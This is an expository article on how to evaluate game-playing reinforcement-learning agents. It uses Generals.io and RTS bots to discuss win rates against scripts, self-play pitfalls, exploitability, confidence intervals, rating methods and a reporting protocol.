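Suppose the scoreboard lists Red with 25 cells and 95 units at turn 120, and with 26 cells and 52 units at turn 122. Blue has not fought Red between those turns. Red's base has produced one unit, so Red has lost 95 + 1 − 52 = 44 units. Apart from Blue's army, only a neutral castle can destroy that many, and 44 is a normal number of defenders, so Red has just captured a castle.

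Blue can also work out the largest army Red could have in one place. Every move leaves at least one unit behind, so 25 of Red's 26 cells must hold at least one unit each. That leaves at most 52 − 25 = 27 units for the remaining cell. If Blue still has 95 units on 25 cells, it could gather up to 71 of them into one army. The castle will take 88 turns to replace the units lost in capturing it, so Blue should probably attack soon.

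Blue still has to find the base, because the totals don't show where anything is. They can also be ambiguous. If Red's army had grown while its land stayed at 25 cells, Red might have been preparing an attack, a defence or the capture of a castle.

### Flobot and Human.exe

Bhatia, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Generally Genius*, called Flobot the champion among publicly available bots. It dates from 2017 and follows simple rules:

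1. Build up units at the base, then send them towards the centre of the map at turn 25 and again at turn 50.
2. In the middle of the game, gather units at the base.
3. When territory produces new units, use those on the border to push forward.
4. After finding an enemy cell, explore the enemy's territory along the path of least resistance.
5. After finding the enemy base, calculate the army needed to capture it, gather that army and attack.

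When several paths are equally short, Flobot favours those that go up and right, so from the bottom right corner it tends to ignore the left half of the map. In 102 games against itself, it won 67% of the time from the bottom left and 29% from the bottom right. (A summary table in the same paper gives 52% and 16%, but also an overall win rate of 44%, which is impossible for a bot playing itself unless some games were draws.) After Bhatia and colleagues removed the preference, they could no longer detect an effect of the starting corner. An agent's win rate against the original Flobot can therefore depend on which corners the bot starts in.

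Human.exe, by a hobbyist known as EklipZ, is much stronger. It has about thirty plans in a fixed order of priority, and each turn it follows the first one that applies. It uses classical algorithms to work out the details. To gather an army, for example, it looks for a connected set of paths that collects many units in few moves.

When an enemy army disappears into the fog, Human.exe also tracks it along several routes the army might have taken. If a mountain range splits the way, for example, the army could be on either side until one side comes into view. The bot uses changes in the scoreboard and the places where armies reappear to estimate how many cells and units are hidden and where the enemy base is. Human.exe mainly has to locate hidden units, whereas microPhantom, the MicroRTS bot, estimated which types of soldier were hidden.

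HASP, a learning agent from 2018, reportedly won 77% of its games against Flobot, but it had also trained with Flobot, as Straka and Schmid (2025) point out in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*. Human.exe wins close to 100% of its games against either HASP or Flobot, according to Straka and colleagues.

Straka and Schmid rated the bots on an Elo scale, where a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, or 64% for a lead of 100 points. They placed HASP 210 points above Flobot, which corresponds to exactly 77%, so the rating probably rests on that one reported result. On this scale, Human.exe should beat HASP about 85% of the time, but it wins nearly always. HASP's result against Flobot, the script it had trained with, therefore made it look stronger than it was.

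### Why self-play needs care

An agent that trains only against itself has no script to exploit, but it can keep cycling through rush, defence and growth. By the time it has learned to expand without a defence, it may have forgotten how to stop a rush. Researchers call this kind of cycle non-transitivity.

Earlier projects dealt with this by controlling which opponents the learner played against. AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, trained in a league of main agents and exploiters. The exploiters trained specifically to beat other agents, which exposed those agents' weaknesses. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman level at the team game Dota 2, trained partly against its current self and partly against past versions. It also received frequent hand-designed rewards.

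Straka and Schmid used similar aids in their 2025 Generals.io agent, zero v3. They started with 347,000 recorded games between people and kept 16,320 that came from the newest version of the game, were not unusually long, and had at least one strong player. They then trained a network to predict the human moves. Straka's walkthrough of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, explains that the players did nothing in many of the discarded games, and that a network trained on those games learned to do nothing too.

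Straka and Schmid improved this imitator through self-play, but it became too aggressive. It spent most of its time gathering units and attacking, and experienced players could hold it off. They therefore added a shaped reward based on a score $\phi(s)$, which is high when the agent has more land, units and castles than its opponent. Each move earns the change in this score:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = r_{\text{win/loss}} + \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

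With $\gamma = 1$ and $\phi$ set to zero at the end of the game, the changes in $\phi$ add up to $-\phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the position where counting starts. No later move can affect that sum. The agent gains points when it takes land, but loses them when it loses the land or the game ends. In MicroRTS, by contrast, an agent could keep the points for three soldiers even if it lost the game.

This kind of shaping doesn't change which policies are best, but it can affect what an agent learns in limited time. According to Straka's walkthrough, agents with different weights for land, units and castles played in visibly different styles.

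Finally, the agent played against a pool of its three most recent earlier versions. These opponents always made their most probable move, because agents that trained against more random opponents had mostly learned to exploit random mistakes. The table shows the share of 2,000 games that each version won against the versions before it.

| Version | Against the imitator | Against self-play only | Against self-play and shaping |
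|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 68.8% | – | – |
| Self-play and shaping | 73.6% | 71.9% | – |
| Self-play, shaping and pool | 73.6% | 78.4% | 70.2% |

The last two versions have the same win rate against the imitator, but one beats the other 70% of the time. If the imitator had been the only test opponent, the pool would have seemed useless.

After 36 hours of training on one graphics card, zero v3 ranked among the top 25 players on the ladder. It won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 59.0%. Against the top five humans, it won only about 10% of its games.

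### Plain self-play with far more games

Straka and colleagues then asked whether an agent could do without the human games, the shaped reward and the pool. Straka's walkthrough describes all three as workarounds for a shortage of experience. The 2025 simulator played only about 3,500 turns per second. Its replacement, which runs on a graphics card, reaches 42.8 million frames per second, where a frame is one game advanced by one turn.

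In a replay of 10,000 ranked games from the public site, the new simulator's board matched the site's own engine on every cell after every turn. The check was worthwhile because teams trained in SMAClite had lost much of their skill when they moved to the original SMAC.

The 2026 agent always plays against its current self, with one network controlling both sides. It gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the game reaches 2,048 turns. Rewards are not discounted. According to Straka's walkthrough, discounting makes a losing agent stall to delay the −1 and a winning agent take unnecessary risks to finish sooner.

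An untrained agent that moves at random almost never finds and captures a base 17 steps away, so it would have hardly any wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore used a curriculum that started with the bases 2–6 steps apart and increased the range in stages to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28. The agent advanced to the next stage when it won at least 60% of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. The agent did not train on these test games.

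Two further techniques came from *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. The paper's program played far above human level after training that cost a few thousand dollars.

One technique is to average the network's parameters over time. If $\theta_t$ are the parameters after training iteration $t$, the program also maintains

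$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

Training continues with $\theta$, but on the ladder the agent plays with $\bar\theta$, the average of $\theta$ over roughly the last thousand iterations. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average preserves ways of dealing with opponents that the current version no longer meets. If so, it partly replaces a pool of past versions of the agent.

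The other technique is to train on only the 25% of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. A move's advantage is an estimate of how much better or worse things went than the network had predicted. Many of the other moves come from games that one side has already as good as won, so the network learns little from them.

The agent still benefits from some human design. Its input records when and where the agent last saw enemy units, marks any base or castle it has found, and includes the last 512 values of the opponent's land and army totals. The programmers chose this information because it helps a player infer what the fog hides, but they did not tell the agent how to use it.

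Training took seven days on four graphics cards. The published settings imply about 40 billion turns of play. At top speed, the simulator could run that many turns in about 15 minutes on one card, so running and training the network took up nearly all of the week.

### Two months on the ladder

Straka and colleagues froze the agent and entered it on the ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, where the site matched it with opponents for rated games. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 games, or 82.5%.

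| Opponents | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Humans rated 90–99 | 263 | 67 | 79.7% |
| Humans rated 80–89 | 198 | 37 | 84.3% |
| Humans rated below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| zero v3 (unrated games) | 22 | 1 | 95.7% |

Mithraaaa and shimatetsu were the two strongest humans, and their rows include games up to 20 September. The result against Mithraaaa is convincing, but the one against shimatetsu is less certain. The agent led shimatetsu 25–17 at the end of the two months, and an evenly matched player would do at least that well about 14% of the time. The agent then won seven of their eight later games, which lowered the probability to about 3% for the whole series.

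The 13–0 record against Human.exe is also a small sample, compatible with a true win rate of about 80%. Another bot, peacemaker 2, won 7 of its 39 games against the agent.

The agent lost more than one game in ten to people rated below 80, which seems high for a player that beats the best humans. Luck probably explains some of these losses, since a player who marches into the fog may find the agent's base by chance. Some of these opponents may also have been stronger than their ratings, because the site subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so a strong player with a new account starts with a low rating.

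The agent's average result over all ladder games depends on which opponents it happened to face, and it played more than a fifth of its games during the two months against one player, Mithraaaa. Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period. The agent came first under each of the six rating settings they used. Its lead was least certain when ratings reflected only about the last ten games, with a 25% chance that some other player was rated at least as high.

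These results are much stronger evidence than a win rate against a script, because the humans could adapt. They played the same frozen agent for months and, according to Straka's walkthrough, the top two knew it was a bot. Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a weakness like TStarBot1's habit of rushing, and still lost about three out of four.

Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer had a similar opportunity against Ataraxos, the program by Sokota and colleagues. He knew that its strategy would not change, but the game archive *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records 15 wins for the program, 1 loss and 4 draws.

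The Generals.io agent's success may come partly from attention rather than strategy. Both sides get one move every half-second, so the agent can't act faster than a person, but it considers the whole board before every move. Straka and Schmid had noticed that their 2025 agent often made useful moves far from the main fight, which most people don't do.

Others soon caught up because Straka and colleagues had published their code. The agent had fallen to second place by the time Straka wrote the walkthrough. Blake Arnold, who entered a 157-entrant contest for Generals bots, reported in September 2026 that the creator of the leading entry also had the top-ranked player on the public site.

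### Which parts of the method mattered

Averaging the parameters took almost no extra computation and helped in all three of the large training runs. The averaged version was weaker for the first few thousand iterations, because the average still included some of the untrained network's parameters. From iteration 4,000 it was always ahead, by 65 Elo points on average and by 32 at the end. A 32-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of direct games.

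To test the filter, Straka and colleagues trained five agents in each of four settings, each for 24 hours on one GPU. Agents that discarded some of their samples finished 150 to 250 points ahead, on average, of those that kept everything. Both groups learned about equally fast from the same number of turns, but filtering shortened each iteration, so the filtered agents completed more iterations. Keeping 25% of samples gave the best average, but one of the five agents in that setting finished below every unfiltered agent. The evidence therefore supports filtering in general more than it supports keeping 25%.

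In the reward experiment, agents with a shaped reward led those rewarded only for winning by 150 points after 24 hours and by about 90 after 48, though two of the four pairs were level by then. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to shrink further with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for the full week. The final agent therefore shows that a reward for winning is enough to reach superhuman play, but not that it works better than a shaped reward.

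Straka and colleagues also did not test a pool of the agent's past versions in the new setup. The 2026 agent differs from zero v3 in its network, its simulator and the amount of training, so its success doesn't show that a pool would be useless. A pool may help most when games are scarce. They do cite a large study by Rudolph and others, in which well-tuned general methods did as well as more elaborate game-theoretic ones on smaller games with hidden information.

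### Signs of a belief about the hidden base

EklipZ programmed Human.exe to estimate the position of the enemy base. Nobody trained the 2026 agent to make such an estimate, but one part of its network seems to contain one.

The network divides the board into 64 patches of 3 by 3 cells. It has 56 attention heads, which weight some parts of the input more than others. Straka and colleagues looked at how much weight one head gave each patch when the network estimated who would win. They compared the most heavily weighted patch to the true position of the enemy base in 2,048 self-play games, about 1.5 million turns in all.

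| Stage of the game | Peak on the right patch | Peak within one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, base not yet seen | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the base | 94% | 99% |
| Uniform random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle of a game is the interesting stage, before the agent has seen the enemy's base and its input marks the position. In one game, the head's attention first formed a broad band around the agent's own base, which fits the rule that the bases start far apart. After the first contact, it narrowed to about a third of the map. Eleven turns later, it was focused more on one patch, although the agent had seen no more of the enemy. This may be because an enemy at one of the closer possible locations would already have attacked.

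However, a random guess is easy to beat. After contact, even a simple rule such as "the base lies in the direction the enemy came from" would do better than 12%, but Straka and colleagues did not test one. They also evaluated the head only in games between copies of the same agent, whose armies may take more predictable routes than a human's.

Straka and colleagues warn that these results "do not establish its causal role in the policy". The head might track the base without influencing the agent's moves, or other parts of the network might contain the same information. Researchers could test this by altering the head's output during games and checking whether the agent then searches for the base in the wrong place.

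## What a win rate against scripted opponents measures

People on the Generals.io ladder had months to look for weaknesses in the agent they were playing. Most of the agents in the earlier sections played only against scripts, which do not search for weaknesses. Game theory has exact definitions for what testing against scripts leaves out.

### Best responses and exploitability

Let $w(\pi, \sigma)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ beats opponent $\sigma$, with a draw counting as half a win. In a game that treats both players alike, the most that either can guarantee is 1/2, which is the value of the game. The best response to $\pi$ is the opponent that holds it to its lowest win rate:

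$$b(\pi) = \arg\min_{\sigma} w(\pi, \sigma)$$

The exploitability of $\pi$ is the distance between that win rate and the value of the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for any kind of reward. For win rates it becomes

$$e(\pi) = \tfrac12 - w(\pi, b(\pi))$$

A policy with exploitability 0 wins at least half its games, on average, against anyone. The maximum is 0.5, for a policy that some opponent beats every time. (Published figures are often two or four times as large, because many researchers use rewards of +1 and −1 and some add up the results from both seats, a total called NashConv.)

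A script $s$ is only one of the possible opponents, so it can't do better against $\pi$ than the best response does. Therefore

$$e(\pi) \ge \tfrac12 - w(\pi, s)$$

A low score against a script shows that a policy is exploitable, but a policy with a high score may still lose badly to another opponent. The plain MicroRTS agent won every game against TMA but only 1% of its games against RAISocketAI, so its exploitability is at least about 0.49 if the map favours neither player.

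By the same argument, the highest score anyone can reach against a script is $\tfrac12 + e(s)$. A win rate against a script therefore depends on how exploitable the script is and on how much of that weakness the agent has found.

### Rush, defence and economy

Suppose a game has only three plans. Defence beats rush, rush beats economy and economy beats defence, each 80% of the time, and two players with the same plan win equally often. Three players each always use a different plan, and a fourth, the mixture, picks one of the three plans at random before each game.

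| Player | Against rush | Against defence | Against economy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rush | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Always defend | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Always economy | 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the only test opponent is a rush script, the defender looks much better than the mixture, winning 80% of games compared with 50%. But an opponent that learns that the defender always defends can switch to economy and win 80% of the games, which no opponent can do against the mixture.

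The cycle among the three plans is an example of non-transitivity. Writing D, R and E for defence, rush and economy,

$$w(D,R) > \tfrac12, \qquad w(R,E) > \tfrac12, \qquad w(E,D) > \tfrac12$$

When an agent does better against some plans than others, its average win rate depends on the mix of test opponents. A defender that wins 80% of its games against rush scripts and 20% against economy scripts averages 60% against two rush scripts and one economy script, but 40% against one rush script and two economy scripts. Researchers usually test against whatever bots are available and rarely balance the pool by plan. Four of the twelve bots in the MicroRTS comparison by Leenders and colleagues were rush scripts.

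Real learning methods show the same conflict between exploiting weak opponents and being hard to exploit. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) compared several methods at Leduc poker, which uses only six cards. The paper's own methods, which train each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones, earned more against a fixed set of bots, but another method, which learns an average of its past play, was less exploitable. Which is better depends on whether the agent will face those bots or someone trying to beat it.

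An agent's result against a very good opponent also doesn't show how badly it can be beaten. Timbers and colleagues trained an ordinary learning agent on 100,000 games of Leduc poker and had it play a near-perfect program. The agent lost 0.72 chips per game on average. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.39 chips per game, slightly more than a best response to a random player would win. The near-perfect program won less than a third of the possible amount because it plays safely and does not adjust to its opponent's mistakes.

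### Other sources of a high or low score

When an agent is tested against the script it trained on, its win rate mainly measures how well it has learned the best response to that script. This specialisation explains why the Mini-RTS agents trained against SIMPLE did so badly against HIT_N_RUN.

A win rate can't rank two agents that both score nearly 100%, as happened with most of the MicroRTS bots. The highest possible score can also be well below 100%. In the example above, nobody can score more than 80% against the rush script, so 78% would be an excellent result there but a mediocre one against a script that always loses to good play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker paper, deals with this by calculating the most that any player could win from each test opponent and reporting the agent's winnings as a fraction of that amount. No one can calculate that maximum for an RTS script, but the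 best published result can serve as a lower limit.

Unequal information changes what a score of 50% means. Tian and colleagues had the same AI play itself in Mini-RTS to check that neither starting position had an advantage, and the first player won 50.0% (± 3.0) of the games. But their learning agents played under fog of war against scripts that could see the whole map. Even a perfect agent might win less than half its games against a perfect opponent with that advantage. Researchers could measure the handicap by training a second set of agents that see the whole map, though this would double the training. They can measure the effect of reaction speed with less computation, by changing how often the script acts and playing the test games again.

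Giving the learner ready-made orders that scripts carry out also inflates its win rate. The win rate of a player that chooses among the same orders at random gives a first estimate of this effect. A short hand-written plan that uses those orders would be a stricter baseline, because most learning agents can beat random play.

### The case for scripts and a failure that self-play hid

Scripts are useful opponents because they take very little compute to run, anyone can download them, and they play the same way years later if the game engine stays the same. An agent's rank on a ladder, by contrast, also depends on how much the other players improve. Results against a script with one simple plan are also easy to interpret. For example, an agent that loses to a rush script has not learned to stop that rush.

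*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) shows what testing against a fixed opponent can reveal. Two players move around a 10-by-10 grid and paint the cells they stand on. They can also lock cells to prevent the opponent from repainting them. Whoever owns more cells after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two separate networks against each other with PPO and regularly had one of them play an opponent that moved at random.

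After 8,000 training games, the network won 73.5% of its games against the random player. After 12,000 it won only 21.6%, although the two networks still each won about half of their games against each other. Each had adjusted to the other's habits, and both had become worse at the game in general. The self-play results alone would not have revealed this decline.

Singh is wrong to describe the outcome as a Nash equilibrium (a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing alone) between two specialised policies. In a symmetric game with a winner and a loser, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its games against any opponent, including one that moves at random. The score of 21.6% therefore means an exploitability of at least 0.284.

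The remedy was to replace the other network with the random player in 20% of training games. Ten networks trained this way won an average of 77.1% of their games against the random player. Because the random player was now both a training opponent and the test, this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The networks could evidently still beat the random player, but they might lose to a simple script that was not used in training. The evidence for the collapse also comes from a single training run in one small game without fog.

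Self-play scores can also be misleadingly high. In another run, Singh left the network's inputs unscaled. One network won 97–100% of its recent games against its partner, but then won 12.6% of its games against the random player.

### Chance in the games and chance in the training

An agent that wins 10 of 20 games has an observed win rate of 50%, but its true win rate could easily be 35% or 65%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The limits below come from the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the agent would win this many games or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, the agent would win this many or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

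| Result | Observed win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 27–73% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| 13 of 13 | 100% | 75–100% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 250 of 500 | 50% | 45.5–54.5% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 50% | 49–51% |

The first two rows show the results of the human who tested the Mini-RTS scripts, against HIT_N_RUN and SIMPLE. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the two scripts had been equally hard, a gap this large would have appeared only about 1% of the time.

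An agent with true win rate $p$ wins 13 games in a row with probability $p^{13}$. This equals 0.025 when $p$ is about 0.75, so the two-sided 95% confidence interval for 13 wins in 13 games has a lower limit of about 75%. Straka and colleagues give 79% for their agent's 13 wins against Human.exe because they calculated only a lower limit, which allowed them to use 0.05 instead of 0.025.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many games. The calculation assumes that the games are independent, but deterministic bots can repeat the same game and human opponents learn from one game to the next. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report that their Stratego program had 15 wins and 1 loss against Pim Niemeijer. That result would have had a probability below 0.00026 if each decisive game were a coin toss, but they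 warn that his games were far from independent.

Playing more test games gives a better estimate of one agent's strength, but not of how strong the next agent would be if the laboratory repeated the training. Singh's ten networks differed only in their random seeds, and their win rates against the random player ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Most played 100 test games, where chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so roughly nine tenths of the variance came from training.

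With $k$ training runs and $n$ test games for each, the standard error of the average win rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $p$ the average win rate. Take $s$ = 12 points and $p$ = 77%, and suppose the laboratory can afford 1,000 test games. If it plays them all with one agent, the standard error is about 12 points. If it divides them among ten agents, the error is 4 points. Even ten runs leave a wide interval for the method's average, about 68–86% in Singh's case.

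Singh also trained one network with rewards for painting and locking cells but none for winning. It won 87.1% of its games against the random player, which is 10 points above the average for the full method but below the 93.9% won by the full-method network with the same random seed. Win rates vary too much between runs for this comparison to show whether the reward for winning helps or hurts.

### Opponents the agent has never met

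Testing on held-out opponents is the most direct check for specialisation. The main drawback is that someone has to write or train them, and they need to play differently from the training opponents. A held-out rush script is hardly a new test for an agent that trained on three other rush scripts. Researchers who see the results will also keep the changes that improve them, so after a few rounds the opponents are no longer truly held out.

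Scores against familiar and held-out opponents are not directly comparable, because one group may be weaker. In *AlphaExploitem*, a perfect player could win 2.375 units per hand from a random player in the training set and 3.208 from a held-out player that bluffs. An agent could therefore win more from the bluffer than from the random player, but a smaller share of the maximum possible.

A laboratory that trains several agents can also have them play each other, which is called cross-play. Lanctot and colleagues used it to find out whether agents that learn together become dependent on each other. They trained pairs in a laser-tag game in which each agent sees only the area around it and scores by hitting the other. After repeating the training with different random seeds, they paired the first agent from one run with the second agent from another. They call the resulting table of scores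 a joint-policy correlation matrix. If $\bar D$ is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ that of strangers, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

On a small map where the agents could see almost everything, the total fell 34.2%, from 30.44 to 20.03. On the map with the least visibility, it fell 71.7%, from 20.15 to 5.71. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the hidden information, though that map was also bigger. Training against a mixture of policies reduced the 71.7% loss to 15.0%. When the agents only had to gather apples or reach a destination, and hardly needed to react to each other, strangers did almost as well as partners.

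The formula suits teams such as SMAC's squads, where researchers could combine soldiers from different training runs. It doesn't work for win rates in a duel, because one player's win is the other's loss and the total is the same for partners and strangers. For duels, each agent's worst result in the table is the useful number, since it gives a lower limit on the agent's exploitability. Cross-play takes little compute once the agents are trained, although ten agents already make 45 pairings. It can miss a weakness shared by agents trained with the same method if none of them has learned to exploit it.

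### Training an opponent to find the weakness

In small games, a computer can find the best response to an agent exactly. *NashDreamer* (2026) records the agent's action probabilities in every situation the agent can distinguish, then searches the whole game tree for the best response. It treats simultaneous moves as two turns, with the first player's move hidden from the second. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes the best response by linear programming, to avoid a weakness of fixed baselines, which can reward brittle agents that exploit one opponent's peculiar flaws.

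*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the exact method on games more than 10,000 times as large as Leduc poker, but relies on matches between agents for its largest games. RTS games are far too large for the exact method. An agent that chooses among nine orders 80 times, as in an average game of Mini-RTS, has $9^{80}$, or about $10^{76}$, possible sequences of orders, even without counting the different things it might see.

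Researchers can freeze the agent and train a second one, an exploiter, to beat it. The frozen agent is then part of the environment, just as a script is, so the exploiter can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. The exploiter's win rate minus 1/2 is a lower bound on the frozen agent's exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues checked how close such an estimate comes to the true value. Their exploiter combined a neural network with a search that had access to the frozen agent's policy. Against trained agents, it found 93% of the exact value in Leduc poker and 97% in the dice game Liar's Dice. In a much larger poker game, it found almost all of the value against a player who acts at random but only 69% against one who always calls, even though that strategy is simple. An agent may therefore still be exploitable when an exploiter finds nothing.

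Recent results suggest that strong exploiters can usually find weaknesses in trained agents. In *Reinforcement Learning*, PPO exploiters eventually won more than half their games against every frozen agent in a two-player fighting game, including agents trained with a league like AlphaStar's and with PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round, out of a maximum of 2, against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The program probably became harder to exploit, but some of the decline may have come from the exploiters learning less well, since a better opponent is also harder to learn from.

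Exploitability alone is a harsh measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs, which is sensible for RTS agents because most of them probably lose to some opponent. An agent that an exploiter learns to beat in an hour of training is much weaker than one that takes a week to beat.

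This takes roughly another training run for each agent tested. A skilled human opponent is an alternative, as in the Stratego match. Sokota and colleagues spread the 20 games over three weeks so that Niemeijer had time to prepare and look for a flaw. They paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, which came to $1,300. Many RTS laboratories could find a good player for that price, though few could find a world champion. The program also played visitors to the 2025 world championship, which tested it against many styles, and won 38 of 40 games.

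### Elo ratings and duplicate scripts

Laboratories with results from matches between many agents usually want to rank them. Elo gives each agent a rating and predicts the win rate between any two from the difference in their ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that these predictions fail when agents beat each other in a cycle. Rush, defence and economy agents in such a cycle all get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% win rate for pairings that one side wins 80% of the time.

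Adding a second, identical rush script makes the failure worse, even though no player changes how it plays. If all four players meet equally often, Elo now puts the defender 53 points above the rush scripts and the economy player 53 points below them. The defender's 106-point lead over the economy player corresponds to a predicted win rate of 65%, but the defender actually wins 20% of their games.

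Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among real programs too. One version of the Go program AlphaGo won 70% of its games against a second version, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first version. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a rating with extra numbers for each agent that can represent cycles, and it predicted all three favourites correctly. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that duplicates can still distort this rating.

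Their solution to the duplicates is Nash averaging. It starts by converting each win rate $p_{ij}$ to log-odds:

$$A_{ij} = \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}$$

In the example, 80% becomes 1.39, 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −1.39. The method then finds weights $q_j$ that add up to 1 and leave no agent in the pool with a positive average against the weighted group. If several sets of weights qualify, it uses the most even one. An agent's rating is its weighted average, $\sum_j q_j A_{ij}$.

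For the pool with two rush scripts, the weights are 1/3 for defence, 1/3 for economy and 1/6 for each rush script. The defender's rating is

$$\tfrac16(1.39) + \tfrac16(1.39) - \tfrac13(1.39) = 0$$

and everyone else's is also 0. The two copies share the weight of one, so adding ten more would change nothing. With the same weights, the defender's average win rate is 50% instead of 60%.

Nash averaging can't make up for a missing opponent. If the pool contains only rush scripts and the defender, all the weight goes to the defender and it gets the top rating. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the user loses control over what counts. A tiny change in the results can also change the weights sharply, which is a problem when every win rate has an error of several points. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that an agent's rating may depend on only a few of the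 available tests. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still lists Elo, voting methods and Nash averaging side by side, so researchers have not settled on one. For a small laboratory with half a dozen scripts, the full table is more informative than any of these ratings, and Nash averaging is most useful for checking whether near-copies dominate the average.

### A reporting protocol for a small laboratory

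A laboratory with one or two machines could do the following for a two-player RTS game:

1. Describe the opponent completely: name, version, difficulty level, faction, style and maps, how often it acts, what it can see and whether it gets extra resources. Change its difficulty setting and confirm that its play changes.
2. Test a random player and a short hand-written plan that use the same orders as the learning agent.
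3. Train at least five agents with different random seeds. Decide before training which version of each to test, and publish every agent's score.
4. Play at least 200 games per agent and opponent, half from each seat, with varied starting positions. Report wins, draws and losses, and count how many of the games were actually different.
5. Give a separate win rate for every opponent, and state the lowest one next to the average. Say which opponents and maps the agents met in training.
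6. Keep back at least two opponents with different plans, and play them only once, after all other decisions are final.
7. Have the trained agents play each other and, if possible, an agent from an earlier paper.
8. Train an exploiter against the agent with the median score, for as long as that agent itself trained. Report how its win rate grew during training.
9. Give one interval for the games of each agent and another for the variation between training runs. Use the second when comparing methods.
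10. Release the agents, the scripts and the recorded games.

Training took a day per agent in the first Mini-RTS, so training the five agents and the exploiter there would take six days. With four scripts, the test games and the cross-play total about 7,000 games, which twelve processors could play in just over a minute.
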